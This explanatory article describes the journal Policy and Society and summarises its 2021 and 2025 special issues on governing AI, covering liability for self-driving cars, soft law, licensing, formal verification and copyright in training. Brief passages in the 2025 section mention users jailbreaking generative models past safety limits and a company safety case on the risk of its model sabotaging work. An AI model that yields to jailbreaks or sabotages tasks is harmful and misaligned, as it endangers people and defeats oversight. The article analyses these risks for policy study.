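# The journal Policy and Society and its special issues on governing AI

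## What is Policy and Society, and how does it choose what to publish on AI?

*Policy and Society* is a peer-reviewed quarterly journal, free to read online, about where public policies come from, how they work and what they lead to. Issues since 2021 have covered the pandemic, blockchain, health systems, giant infrastructure projects and the use of evidence in government. The journal has also published two special issues on artificial intelligence, one on AI and robotics in 2021 and one on generative AI in January 2025. Araz Taeihagh of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore (NUS) edited both. Two separate articles, from 2024 and 2026, also discuss AI.

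A special issue is a journal issue whose articles address one theme. Usually a guest editor gathers the articles and writes the introduction. *Policy and Society* calls this a themed or thematic issue. Governance covers all the ways, including law, in which a society steers an activity through governments, companies, experts and citizens. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which maps technical work that could support AI policy, defines it more narrowly as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The wider sense suits this journal better because several of its authors write about corporate influence and public debate as much as about binding decisions. Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned from large datasets. *A framework for governance of Generative AI*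 (2025), a summary of Taeihagh's second introduction by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), defines it in almost the same way.

### History and publishers

The journal began as *Policy, Organisation and Society* in 1981 or 1982. *About this journal*, a page on the website of its former publisher, Taylor & Francis, gives 1981, while *Policy and Society*, an entry in Researcher.Life's index of journals, gives 1982. The publisher's date deserves more weight. The later date probably comes from counting back one volume a year from volume 22, which belongs to 2003.

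The journal took its new name in 2003. Taylor & Francis lists the old title as ending in 2002, but the library catalogue EconBiz places the change within volume 22, with the first issue of 2003 under the old name and the second under the new one.

The University of Sydney published the journal until 2005, according to the catalogue entry for *Policy and society* at Heidelberg University Library. Elsevier published it until 2016, and Taylor & Francis from 2017 to 2021. Oxford University Press took over on 1 January 2022, starting with volume 41, issue 1, according to the transfer notice, ISSN's *Policy & society (Online)* (2021). The first AI issue is volume 40, issue 2, so Taylor & Francis published it. The contents list in EconPapers' *Policy and Society* puts everything from 2021 onwards under Oxford, which is wrong for the 2021 issues.

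Cambridge University Press lists Policy and Society among its forthcoming journals as "new in 2027". This would be the journal's third change of publisher since 2016, and Oxford's current fees and licences for authors may not apply after the move.

### Editors, fees and citation counts

EconPapers lists Daniel Béland, Giliberto Capano, Michael Howlett and M. Ramesh as the journal's current editors. Ramesh works at NUS, and the editorial office has an NUS address. A guide for authors from Cirad, a French research centre, lists the charge for publishing an article as $1,634. An older Cirad entry, written when the journal took only themed issues, listed no charge because support from NUS's Lee Kuan Yew School made a waiver possible. The guest editor of both AI issues belongs to that school.

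Policy and Society's *Instructions to Authors* also lists the $1,634 charge. Oxford waives it for corresponding authors in listed developing countries, some universities pay it under agreements with Oxford, and other authors who can't pay may ask the editors for a waiver. Articles appear under one of two Creative Commons licences, one of which excludes commercial reuse. Authors may also deposit the published version in a public repository immediately, as Sherpa Romeo's *Policy and Society* (2022) confirms. Both AI issues are free to read. EconPapers mistakenly lists the introduction to the second issue, Taeihagh (2025), *Governance of Generative AI*, as open only to subscribers.

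The journal ranks high by the usual measures. On its Bluesky account, Policy and Society reports a CiteScore of 12.0 for 2024, which puts it third of 738 journals in political science and international relations and third of 242 in public administration. Its CiteScore in 2020 was 5.6. CiteScore, from the citation database Scopus, is the average number of citations that a journal's articles receive over four years. The better-known impact factor uses a two-year window and was 4.231 in 2020. More recent impact factors are less reliable. Journal Metrics' *Policy and Society* lists one of 6.1, labelled 2025, but also names Elsevier as the publisher, which is nine years out of date.

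These averages show that scholars cite the journal often. They don't show whether a particular article is sound or whether any government acted on it, and a few heavily cited articles can raise the average. The 2024 CiteScore covers only articles published from 2021 to 2024, so it includes the first AI issue but not the second. Taylor & Francis advised readers of Policy and Society to judge an article on its own merits and never by the journal's metrics.

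### How a special issue comes about

A special issue starts with a proposal. Under Policy and Society's *Instructions for thematic issues*, the prospective guest editor sends the journal's editors five or six pages explaining the theme, its importance for policy research and the existing literature. The proposal also lists eight to twelve articles, with authors and abstracts of 100 to 200 words, and explains how the articles are linked and how the authors will pay the publication charges. The editors judge the proposal on its quality, the coherence of the set and its fit with the journal's aims. The rules were slightly different when the 2021 issue was being prepared and Taylor & Francis published the journal. Four pages were enough then, and the editors also considered the size of the potential readership, which may have helped a proposal about AI.

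Authors submit full manuscripts only after approval, and the current limit is 8,000 words. Each manuscript goes through double-blind review, in which the authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The guest editor and the editors-in-chief can reject a manuscript at any stage, so the journal instructs guest editors to ask for more articles than they need. The 2025 AI issue has seven articles besides its introduction, one below the current minimum of eight. Some articles may have been dropped during review, or the issue may have followed an older norm, since Taylor & Francis described a typical issue as having six or seven articles.

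Oxford puts each accepted article online as soon as the copyedited and proofed version is ready, and assigns it to a numbered issue later, sometimes much later. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, dated their text 27 March 2024. When they posted it on the paper-sharing site SSRN that May, it had its permanent identifier from the journal but no volume or page numbers. It became part of the January 2025 issue, so some reference lists date it to 2024 and others to 2025. The earlier date matters more when testing the paper's argument against events, because the authors could only draw on what they knew in the spring of 2024.

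Much of the choosing happens before anyone reviews an article. The editors approve a theme and a guest editor, and the guest editor proposes the authors. Reviewers can reject an article, but they can't add one that nobody invited. Each AI issue is therefore one scholar's selection from the field, and a gap in it may reflect who was invited as much as the state of research. One advantage is that a guest editor can make sure lawyers, computer scientists and political scientists all write for the same issue, which a journal that waits for submissions can't count on.

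Elsevier advertised *Policy and Society* as a journal of themed issues only, and Taylor & Francis kept the rule, so in 2021 a scholar with a finding about AI had to fit it into an approved theme or publish it elsewhere. The editors have accepted individual articles since 2023, as Cirad notes, though they want work that advances policy theory and generally discourage case studies that don't. Daniel Schiff's 2024 article on the American debate about AI policy seems to have been accepted this way, since the other articles in the issue, on subjects such as COVID-19, street-level managers and peatland conservation, share no common theme.

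### The articles on AI

The most recent addition is *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), which discusses the influence of the largest technology companies over policy. It follows up an article by the same three authors in the 2025 issue. NUS presented the paper to a general audience on 12 August 2026 in *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools it shapes the rules*. At that time, the paper's reference had an article number but not yet a volume or issue.

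| Publication | Place in the journal | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Special issue on AI and robotics, 2021 | Volume 40, issue 2 | 8 |
| Schiff on framing and public influence in US AI policy, 2024 | Volume 43, issue 3 | 1 |
| Special issue on generative AI, 2025 | Volume 44, issue 1 | 8 |
| Khanal and colleagues on Big Tech, 2026 | Online, article puag005 | 1 |

The 2025 issue opens with Taeihagh's introduction. Simon Chesterman writes about intellectual property, Marijn Janssen about generative AI as a complex adaptive system, and Shaleen Khanal, Hongzhou Zhang and Taeihagh about Big Tech. Inga Ulnicane examines power and politics in the controversies over governing the technology, and Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell rethink its regulation. Federico Cugurullo and Ying Xu look at city government, and Noah Oder and Daniel Béland look at low-skilled workers.

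No third AI issue had appeared by the summer of 2026. The EconPapers list, dated 23 June 2026, runs to volume 45, issue 1, which is about governing crises. The list omits volume 44, issue 2, which is probably the special issue on the "dark side" of policymaking that Policy and Society announced in October 2025. One subject of that special issue is Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for raising welfare debts automatically, but the issue isn't about AI. The only AI theme on the journal's own list of upcoming issues is the generative AI issue itself. That is weak evidence about 2026, though, because the journal's list is undated and still includes "Cultures of Evidence", a theme it published in 2024.

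### Editors as authors

Taeihagh wrote or co-wrote two of the eight articles in each special issue, including the introduction. Béland, one of the journal's four editors, co-wrote another article in the 2025 issue. Three of the eight articles in that issue therefore have an author with an editorial role in the journal or the issue.

Under Policy and Society's instructions, editors and editorial board members take no part in reviewing or deciding on their own manuscripts, which other editors handle independently. "Editorial notes and similar materials" are exempt. The rule applies to Béland's article. Taeihagh's position is less clear, because the rule covers editors and board members but doesn't mention guest editors, for whom the journal has separate guidelines. It is also unclear whether an introduction counts as an editorial note. Taeihagh's 2025 introduction is much more than a note,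 since it runs to 22 pages and sets out its own framework for governing generative AI.

None of this is evidence that anyone acted improperly. Guest editors usually write the introduction, and without it Taeihagh's share falls to one article in seven. The more practical concern is that some of the articles are not independent of each other. Taeihagh is an author of five of the eighteen articles in the table, including both on Big Tech. The claim that a few companies are gaining too much power over policy appears in the 2025 introduction and in the Big Tech articles, but these come largely from one group of authors and should not count as separate confirmation.

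## What did the 2021 issue say about governing AI and robots?

The first AI issue grew out of a workshop at NUS's Lee Kuan Yew School on 30 and 31 August 2019. Several of the articles went online in 2020, and *Governance of artificial intelligence* (Taeihagh, 2021) introduced the full set the following June, so the whole issue predates ChatGPT.

The issue deals only with narrow AI, which performs tasks in a restricted domain, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Taeihagh treats general AI, which could apply its abilities across different contexts, as a matter for the future. The articles therefore discuss cars, care robots, online platforms and government plans for such systems.

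### The case for shared and flexible rules

Taeihagh begins with machine learning. Older programs followed rules people had written, while a machine-learning system derives its rules from large amounts of data. Its makers often can't explain why it reached a decision, and a small change in the input can produce very different behaviour. The system also encounters "corner cases", situations its training didn't prepare it for. Taeihagh attributes fatal crashes of partly automated Teslas to such cases.

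AI systems that adapt their own rules weaken liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. The law on machines assumes that a human operator controls the tool. The operator of an adaptive system loses that control, and the manufacturer can say that nobody could have foreseen the error. Accountability also suffers. A regulator can order a company to explain its algorithm, but even experts can't always interpret the result, and companies hide some of the workings to protect trade secrets or prevent attacks.

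Abungu (2026) rejects this reasoning about liability in *Negligence Law Should Address the Foreseeability of Harms Caused by Autonomous AI*. Abungu argues that opacity and unpredictability are not inherent features of advanced AI, and that a developer shouldn't escape a negligence claim just because the exact route to the harm was novel or obscure. This is a good answer to the manufacturer's excuse, since releasing a system nobody can predict is a decision a court can judge. It helps less with proof, because the injured person still needs evidence about the system, and the company holds most of it.

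Companies also know far more about AI than regulators do. Taeihagh gives Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple as examples, and argues that governments lack the information to write precise laws. Legislators then fall behind, or write rules so general that programmers can avoid responsibility. Some legislators keep the rules vague on purpose to leave room for experiments.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026) is much less worried about slow legislation. He argues that lawmakers since the printing press have responded to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then brittle special rules that protect established firms and push aside older legal principles. If he is right, governments may do less damage by waiting than by legislating quickly.

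In the meantime, governments and industry bodies have relied on soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and codes that create expectations but aren't directly enforceable. Soft law is quick to revise, but companies can ignore it, guidelines may conflict, and the companies with the most at stake help write it. Taeihagh warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

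Taeihagh therefore looks to two other approaches. In hybrid governance, the state shares rule-making with private bodies, for example through industry standards under public oversight. Gahnberg (2021) gives an example in *What rules?*, another article in the issue. The Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body, wrote a six-level scale of vehicle automation, and the US Department of Transportation made manufacturers responsible for classifying their vehicles by it. In adaptive governance, regulators revise rules in steps as new information arrives. One form is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under temporary rules while the regulator watches and adjusts the rules.

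Taeihagh cautions that hybrid governance needs a continuing check on the balance of power between public and private bodies, and that few studies have examined how any of these frameworks works in practice or which part of government should lead. Taeihagh is also wary of writing legal rules into the machines themselves, for instance by making a robot's camera blur faces automatically. Many rules have exceptions that require judgement, and opaque software makes it easier to hide the fact that a rule has been manipulated.

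The larger problem is that the remedy depends on knowledge that Taeihagh says governments lack. If companies know more than regulators and already shape soft law to suit their own interests, hybrid governance gives them an official role in writing the rules. Public oversight corrects for this only if the regulator can tell what an industry standard leaves out. Adaptive governance has a similar weakness, because regulators can't revise a rule in response to information they never receive.

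### What governments had written down

Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), examined how policy documents present governance as the answer to public disputes about AI. They studied policy framing, the way a document or speaker defines a problem, which makes some solutions look natural and others irrelevant. Six people coded the relevant passages in 49 documents from 2016 to 2018, written by governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups in the European Union and the United States.

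Taeihagh's introduction puts the sample at more than 60 documents. It also describes a comparison between countries, whereas the article concentrates on common themes. This summary probably reflects an earlier plan for the article, so the introduction's accounts of the other articles need some caution too.

According to the documents, society's needs get too little attention partly because a few large companies control the development of AI. The proposed remedy is a more active state and more public involvement. Ulnicane and colleagues found that the documents describe the state as promoting AI, helping others develop it, protecting people from its risks and bringing the different sides together, all at once. But a government that wants rapid adoption may judge safety less strictly, and the documents offer little guidance on such conflicts. They also barely discuss the cost of public consultation,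 lasting disagreement, or the risk that powerful interests take over the process. Ulnicane and colleagues cite the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, which industry representatives dominated. Critics called its guidelines "ethics washing", meaning talk about ethics that delays binding law.

The article's best example of framing is that governments wrote separate AI strategies at all. They could have discussed AI as one tool among several in their plans for health or climate change. Separate strategies put the technology ahead of the social problem.

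This is evidence about rhetoric, as the authors acknowledge, and it can't show what governments did. The sample is also uneven, because five of the 49 documents come from one British parliamentary group and its partner, the Big Innovation Centre.

Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, compared 12 governments' AI strategies, from countries as different as Canada, China and the United Arab Emirates. All but the Chinese and American strategies emphasised ethical principles. Very few placed limits on how companies could develop or use AI. Industry had also helped to draft them. A Facebook executive contributed to the British plan, a former chief executive of Nokia worked on the Finnish one, and the South Korean committee had 25 members from the private sector and five from government. Industry generally held at least a third of the seats on the bodies that would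 oversee AI.

The strategies left it unclear who would make the rules and for how long. Radu calls this "functional indetermination" and considers it a deliberate way for governments to keep their options open. The vagueness is clear from the texts, but they are weaker evidence that it was deliberate, because a government that hadn't yet worked out its plans would have written much the same thing.

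A later comparison of national strategies, *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023), found that EU countries stressed control, while Britain, the United States and Ireland stressed promotion and left the lead to the private sector. According to *The second generation of national AI strategies* (Radu, 2024), more than 60 countries had a strategy by August 2024, and eight had updated theirs. The 12 strategies in the 2021 article therefore come from early adopters, most of them rich countries.

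### AI as a delegated decision

Gahnberg focuses on systems that make decisions somebody has delegated to them, in ways that are hard to predict or explain. Whether such a system counts as "intelligent" matters little in this account. Gahnberg calls it an artificial agent and takes its four basic properties from a standard textbook by Russell and Norvig. Each property gives rule-makers something to control.

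| Property | What the designer decides | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | What counts as success | A German ethics commission said that self-driving cars should not choose between victims by age or gender |
| Environment | Where the agent operates | Volvo could test self-driving cars on only 50 km of road in and around Gothenburg |
| Actuators | What the agent can do | Twitter allowed automated accounts but barred them from liking tweets automatically |
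| Sensors | What information the agent receives | EU data protection law limits the personal data that an advertising system can use |

The same four questions apply to a spam filter and to a weapon, so researchers can use them to compare rules from very different fields. They can also use them to find gaps, such as when a country has many rules about where a car may drive itself but none about what it must be able to detect. Gahnberg adds that listing a rule doesn't prove that anyone obeys it. Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to follow the user, is a rule about sensors, but it never came into wide use.

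### Care robots and online platforms

Tan and Taeihagh studied robots in care for older people in Singapore, where the government has supported their use because the population is ageing and workers are scarce. According to Taeihagh's introduction, they review the robots' uses and risks, which include breaches of privacy, loss of dignity and effects on care workers. They then compare the government's response with six possible strategies: doing nothing about a risk, preventing it, taking precautions, controlling it, tolerating it or adapting to it. They connect the response to policy capacity, meaning the skills and resources a government has for making and carrying out policy. Singapore is a small, wealthy city-state, so its experience may be a poor guide for governments with fewer skills and resources.

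For their article on Australia and New Zealand, Dickinson, Smith and colleagues interviewed policymakers, care providers, robot suppliers and technology experts, and identified three dilemmas. The first is between independence and surveillance, since a robot that lets someone live alone for longer may also monitor them all day. The second concerns how robots change human contact, and the third concerns the relationship between giving and receiving care. Taeihagh's list of interviewees includes no care recipients, although they would live with the robots.

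Di Porto and Zuppetta concluded that the European Union could not rely on online platforms to regulate their own disclosures about algorithms. Consumers and small businesses often don't understand what an algorithmic decision means for them, EU data protection law doesn't account for these differences in understanding, and platforms can manipulate the information they provide. They proposed enforced co-regulation, in which both platforms and consumers take part and each consumer receives a disclosure suited to their needs. Of all the proposals in the issue, this comes closest to a working design for hybrid governance. Its weak point is the personal disclosures, because a platform would have to know a good deal about a consumer to write one, and Di Porto and Zuppetta object that platforms misuse that kind of advantage.

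### Who pays after a crash?

The liability problem is easiest to see with cars. Leiman (2021), in *Law and Tech Collide*, examined driver assistance systems, which many cars already have and which warn of danger, monitor the driver, and can brake or steer. In places where compensation depends on fault, an injured person has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Leiman asks whether it is still reasonable to drive without assistance systems if they prevent crashes. Flinders University's *Liability laws must address cars' safety features* (2020) quotes Leiman's comparison with seat belts, which is instructive but inexact because an assistance system can override the driver.

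The Australian Lawyers Alliance gives an example in *Navigating liability*. Freddie's self-driving car doesn't recognise Louise's approaching car, which has right of way. The cars collide, and both people are badly injured.

Under a fault rule such as Queensland's, Louise has to show that a driver or owner did something wrong. If Freddie had been driving, his compulsory insurance would have paid. But he wasn't, and the car is not a legal person that can be negligent. Morgan describes the same gap in England and Wales in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*. Louise could sue the manufacturer, but she would probably have to prove a defect in software that she can't inspect. Her case challenges Gregory Dickinson's preference for older legal principles, because the older fault principle leaves her without a simple claim.

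The answer changes if Freddie's car had only driver assistance and he was supposed to be watching the road. The human driver is then usually responsible, though the manufacturer may be liable if a defect contributed, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Who cops the blame if you're hit by a self driving car*. Robertson (2024) argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that American carmakers should share the responsibility because their marketing encouraged drivers to trust these systems.

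Under a no-fault scheme such as Victoria's, Louise and Freddie can both claim for their injuries without proving who caused the crash. But compulsory insurance doesn't cover property damage, as Mondaq's *When good cars turn bad* notes, so it won't replace either car. The scheme also bears the cost of a software error unless it can recover the money from the manufacturer.

In Britain, the insurer of Freddie's car would pay first, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes insurers liable when a car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer could then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. Louise would not have to argue about the software, which would be left to two companies that can afford experts. Cowell Clarke's *Autonomous vehicles liability issues* lists exceptions for unauthorised changes to the software and for contributory negligence, where the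 injured person was partly to blame. The rule took effect in April 2021, after Leiman's article had gone online. It doesn't cover ordinary driver assistance, Leiman's main subject, because a car with a supervising driver is not driving itself.

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, which requires self-driving systems to be at least as safe as human drivers. Australia has moved more slowly. Bicycle Network's *How will injury insurance work with automated vehicles* (2019) reported that the National Transport Commission had recommended that year that the states extend their injury schemes to crashes caused by automated systems and give insurers a way to recover the cost from those at fault. In April 2025, HSF Kramer's *Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia* still described a national safety law as expected in 2026. The planned law would make the companies behind the systems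 responsible for safety. Barry Nilsson's *The future of driving in Australia* described changes to injury insurance as a separate task for the states.

Australia has regulated driver assistance through vehicle standards. Insurance Business' *IAG field trial explores how Australians engage with ADAS* reports that all new cars have needed automatic emergency braking since March 2025. This partly answers Leiman's question for new cars, but only if drivers leave the systems on. Hines's *New IAG study* reports research by an insurer and a university in which 60% of drivers disabled safety systems. Courts may have to decide whether it is negligent to switch off a system that would have prevented a crash.

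### What the limit to narrow AI left out

The limit made sense in 2019, when most successful AI systems did one kind of job. It also meant that every machine in the issue had an obvious setting, such as a road or a care home, and that setting usually had its own body of law. In 2026 a single general-purpose system can write software, produce mathematical proofs and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Rules for one sector cover only part of what it does, and its developer may know nothing about the use that led to a harm.

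Gahnberg expected the framework of four properties to cover future systems, and the idea of delegated decisions suits today's AI agents. But the properties are harder to define for these agents, because a user can give one a new goal in a sentence and connect it to new tools in minutes, which changes its measure of success, its environment and its possible actions. A rule for the developer alone would miss much of this, because the business that deploys the agent and the person who instructs it also shape what it does.

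The limit also affected the issue's view of work. Drawing on earlier studies, Taeihagh expected automation to affect routine, middle-skilled jobs most and considered creative work in science and engineering safer. AI systems now do some of that creative work. The introduction also mentions intellectual property only as a reason for companies to keep algorithms secret. It doesn't discuss whether companies may train AI on other people's writing and pictures, a question that became pressing once AI systems could produce both.

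## How does the 2025 issue propose to regulate generative AI?

The 2025 issue proposes rules for generative AI models, for the material that goes into them and for the organisations that use them. These systems can draft a contract, write a program or fake a photograph, whereas each system covered in the 2021 issue did one kind of job.

### Taeihagh's risks and framework

Taeihagh's introduction starts with the failings of the technology itself. A generative system can hallucinate, which means it produces false information, such as an invented court case, as fluently as true information. Users can jailbreak it by wording a request to get past its safety limits. It can also leak sensitive information. Taeihagh repeats two concerns from the 2021 issue, opacity and loss of control, and adds risks from poor training data and from the way people design and install the systems.

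These failings create problems for governments. ANZSOG explains that developers have collected data from the internet without permission, which raises questions of copyright and fairness. Criminals can also use realistic fake media for fraud. Taeihagh also lists bias, privacy, effects on society, imbalances of power, limited public engagement, the public sector's own difficulties and the need for international cooperation.

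Generative AI differs from the AI discussed in the 2021 issue mainly in how widely harm can spread. A faulty care robot endangers the people near it, while anyone with an internet connection can copy a jailbreak posted online. Convincing misinformation has also become much quicker to produce. ANZSOG contrasts generative AI with earlier systems, many of which followed fixed rules, but the 2021 introduction already started from machine learning.

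Under Taeihagh's framework, governments would be adaptive, participatory and proactive. The 2021 introduction had already recommended adaptive governance. To be participatory, governments would give the public a larger say, and to be proactive, they would act before harm has spread. They would also build their staff's skills and use sandboxes and pilot programmes to learn how the technology behaves.

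Neither the article's abstract nor ANZSOG's summary puts these tasks in order, and the three aims can conflict. For example, a proactive regulator would act the day a new jailbreak exposes instructions for making a poison, without waiting for the public consultation that a participatory approach requires. Building expertise seems the best place to start, because a regulator that can't test a model can't run a useful sandbox or judge a company's account of the risks. Expertise won't remove other weaknesses of flexible rules, which *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) says include insufficient oversight, regulatory uncertainty and capture.

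### Why an agency can't check a neural network like an aircraft

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) proposes a more definite programme and is the article closest to research on AI safety. Russell co-wrote the textbook from which Gahnberg took the four properties of an artificial agent. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced the article's publication on 5 June 2024 (*When Code Isn't Law*, 2024), so the proposal is older than most of the laws against which it can now be tested.

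An airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers calculate its strength from the known properties of the materials and load a real wing in a test rig, and the aviation regulator compares the result with the requirement. If the wing breaks too early, the engineers can find the part that failed and redesign it. A nuclear regulator can similarly check a reactor's cooling system against a written specification.

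A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that nobody writes. The developer chooses a design, a dataset and a measure of success, and training gradually adjusts the numbers until the network scores well. Judge and colleagues argue that the behaviour therefore emerges unpredictably from training, and that nobody can directly analyse, specify or audit such a system against regulations. Suppose a rule forbids chatbots to explain how to make nerve gas. An inspector can't look for the line of code that enforces it, because there isn't one. Testers can ask thousands of questions, but good answers don't rule out a failure on a question they didn't think of, and jailbreaks exploit such failures.

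The contrast with older technologies is a little too sharp. Medicines regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show how well they work and how often they do harm. But a drug trial covers one use at a known dose, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and some try to make it misbehave. Test results for a model are evidence, but they support a weaker conclusion than an aircraft certificate does.

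Judge and colleagues propose adapting the expert agency, which has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. They want policymakers to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into designs that could be proven safe. They think effective governance will probably need consolidated authority, licensing, compulsory disclosure about training data and models, formal verification and the ability to intervene quickly.

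### One agency and a licence

Consolidating authority would help because hospitals, banks and schools may all use the same model, and a single body could gather the few experts who understand it. But aviation also shows the risk of a regulator relying on the companies it oversees. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American aviation agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own staff. An AI agency would probably depend on companies even more.

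*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating an American licensing agency could also take years, and that defining terms and setting precise criteria for licences would be among its main problems. The agency would usually have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before changing its criteria, while developers release new models every few months.

A licensing regime requires companies to get permission before building or releasing certain models. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, two campaign groups, support a tiered federal scheme for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrow AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* objects that proposals for AI agencies and licences often lack detail about both the problem and the mechanism, and have little empirical basis. These details matter because the thresholds and tests in a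 licensing law determine whom it affects.

Licensing would probably favour established companies somewhat. Much of the cost of applying is the same for large and small firms, but large firms can spread it over more customers. Established companies would also be the obvious advisers on the tests. But a tiered scheme can exempt small models, and the paperwork would add little to the costs of a company that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would have more trouble, because they can't promise to control later uses.

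American federal policy has moved away from the idea. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, President Trump's order of June 2026 lets leading developers share models with federal evaluators voluntarily and explicitly rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. Connecticut passed legislation in May 2026 that relies on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI systems, according to the references in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). This approach is closer to the hybrid governance discussed in the 2021 issue than to regulation by one powerful agency.

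A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that approval before release concentrates on how companies build systems and how those systems score in tests, and neglects how they behave in real use. This is a good argument for monitoring after release, but the earlier check is still useful because nobody can recall every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Can anyone prove that a large model is safe?

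Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Researchers have done this for small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved several properties of an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions, for example that it raises no alarm when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each of the system's networks had 300 artificial neurons, whereas large language models are millions of times bigger.

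Size may not remain the main obstacle, since AI systems can now produce difficult proofs, but somebody still has to define what the proof should show. Engineers can express "far enough away" as a distance, but nobody has a comparable definition of "don't help anyone commit fraud", because the same letter may be honest from one sender and fraudulent from another.

A regulator that required such a proof for a licence today would have to refuse every large language model. Formal verification therefore fits better with the other half of Judge and colleagues' plan, research into new designs. With current models, it is more realistic to verify the ordinary software around them, such as a control that stops an AI agent from making a payment until a person approves it.

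The closest substitute in use is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Nuclear operators have long written them. In October 2025 Anthropic published a similar document on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the reasoning. A safety case can address dangers that nobody can define mathematically, but its conclusion depends on judgement. Anthropic wrote the argument about its own model, and no American agency could have blocked the model if the argument had been weak.

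### Disclosure and rapid intervention

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the other two measures. It allows the European Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it requires developers to publish a summary of their training material. California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, which gives officials some warning but much less power to intervene.

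Disclosure about training data fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because if behaviour emerges unpredictably from training, a regulator who knows what a model was trained on still can't work out what it will do. The information may reveal some dangers, such as a large collection of virus research, but it is probably most useful to the writers and artists whose work the developer copied.

### Copyright in training and in outputs

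Chesterman (2025), in *Good models borrow, great models steal*, asks whether the creators or owners of training data should receive compensation, and who owns what generative AI models produce. On both questions, Chesterman weighs cheaper content against the risk that some careers and industries become unsustainable.

In *Is ChatGPT Just A Copycat?*, an October 2023 newspaper article that led to the longer one, Chesterman treats pirated material as the simplest case in principle. Proving its use is hard because developers keep their training data secret. The photo agency Getty Images had unusually good evidence against Stability AI, whose image generator produced pictures with distorted versions of Getty's watermark. Even then, Getty might have had to prove infringement image by image.

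A developer in the United States can also plead fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Google largely won its dispute over scanning books because it showed readers only snippets, which didn't replace the books. Chesterman thinks generative AI is different because its output can compete with the works the AI was trained on.

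American judges have since disagreed about that argument. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, and rejected the complaint about competing works. He also ruled that fair use did not excuse the millions of pirated books Anthropic kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In the same week Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued it offered too little evidence of market harm. But he added that a flood of competing machine-written works could defeat a fair use defence in many cases, which is almost exactly Chesterman's point. The settlement supports Chesterman on piracy, but it doesn't establish that developers must pay for training on books they obtained lawfully.

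Two European rulings of November 2025 also reached different outcomes. The High Court in London rejected most of Getty's separate British case, finding that Stability AI's model did not store copies of the pictures. A court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce.

Singapore tried to settle the question by legislation. Since 2021 its copyright law has allowed copying for "computational data analysis" if the user has lawful access to the work. Chesterman doubted that this clearly covered generative AI, since analysing text to recommend a book is quite different from using it to write more text. The government rejected this narrower reading in the Ministry of Law's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026), which ran from August to October. In its view, the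 exception covers training generative models, including commercial ones, but not any infringing output they later produce.

Chesterman thinks generative AI may reach a settlement like the one in the music industry, where lawsuits closed the file-sharing service Napster and licensed services replaced it. A small market for "legitimate" models already exists. Adobe trained its Firefly image tools on licensed and public-domain works, and Shutterstock promised a fund for its contributors. Developers could also share revenue with copyright owners, as YouTube does, or let owners opt out through robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away.

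The opt-out is the weakest of these remedies. According to a consultation by Singapore's Ministry of Law, robots.txt isn't legally binding there. Owners can put their work behind a paywall, and a developer who bypasses the paywall loses the copyright exception. But a contract term that excludes the exception is void. An author who wants an article to be free to read online therefore has little control over its use in training.

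Licensing has made more progress. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reported on talks between record companies and the AI music services Suno and Udio in June 2025, but had not yet seen an authorised system work at scale. Universal settled with Udio that October, and Warner settled with both services in November, with plans for licensed products. AEI, an American think tank, warns that such payments could keep out new developers and favour companies that already own large datasets. If so, Chesterman's remedy would strengthen some of the firms whose power other articles in the issue criticise.

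Musicians didn't do very well out of the earlier settlement either, as the writer Karpf complains in a passage that Pixel Envy's *The Evitability of Copyright Changes Due to Generative 'A.I.'* discusses. A licence pays whoever owns the rights, often a publisher or record company, so how much the writer or singer gets depends on their contract.

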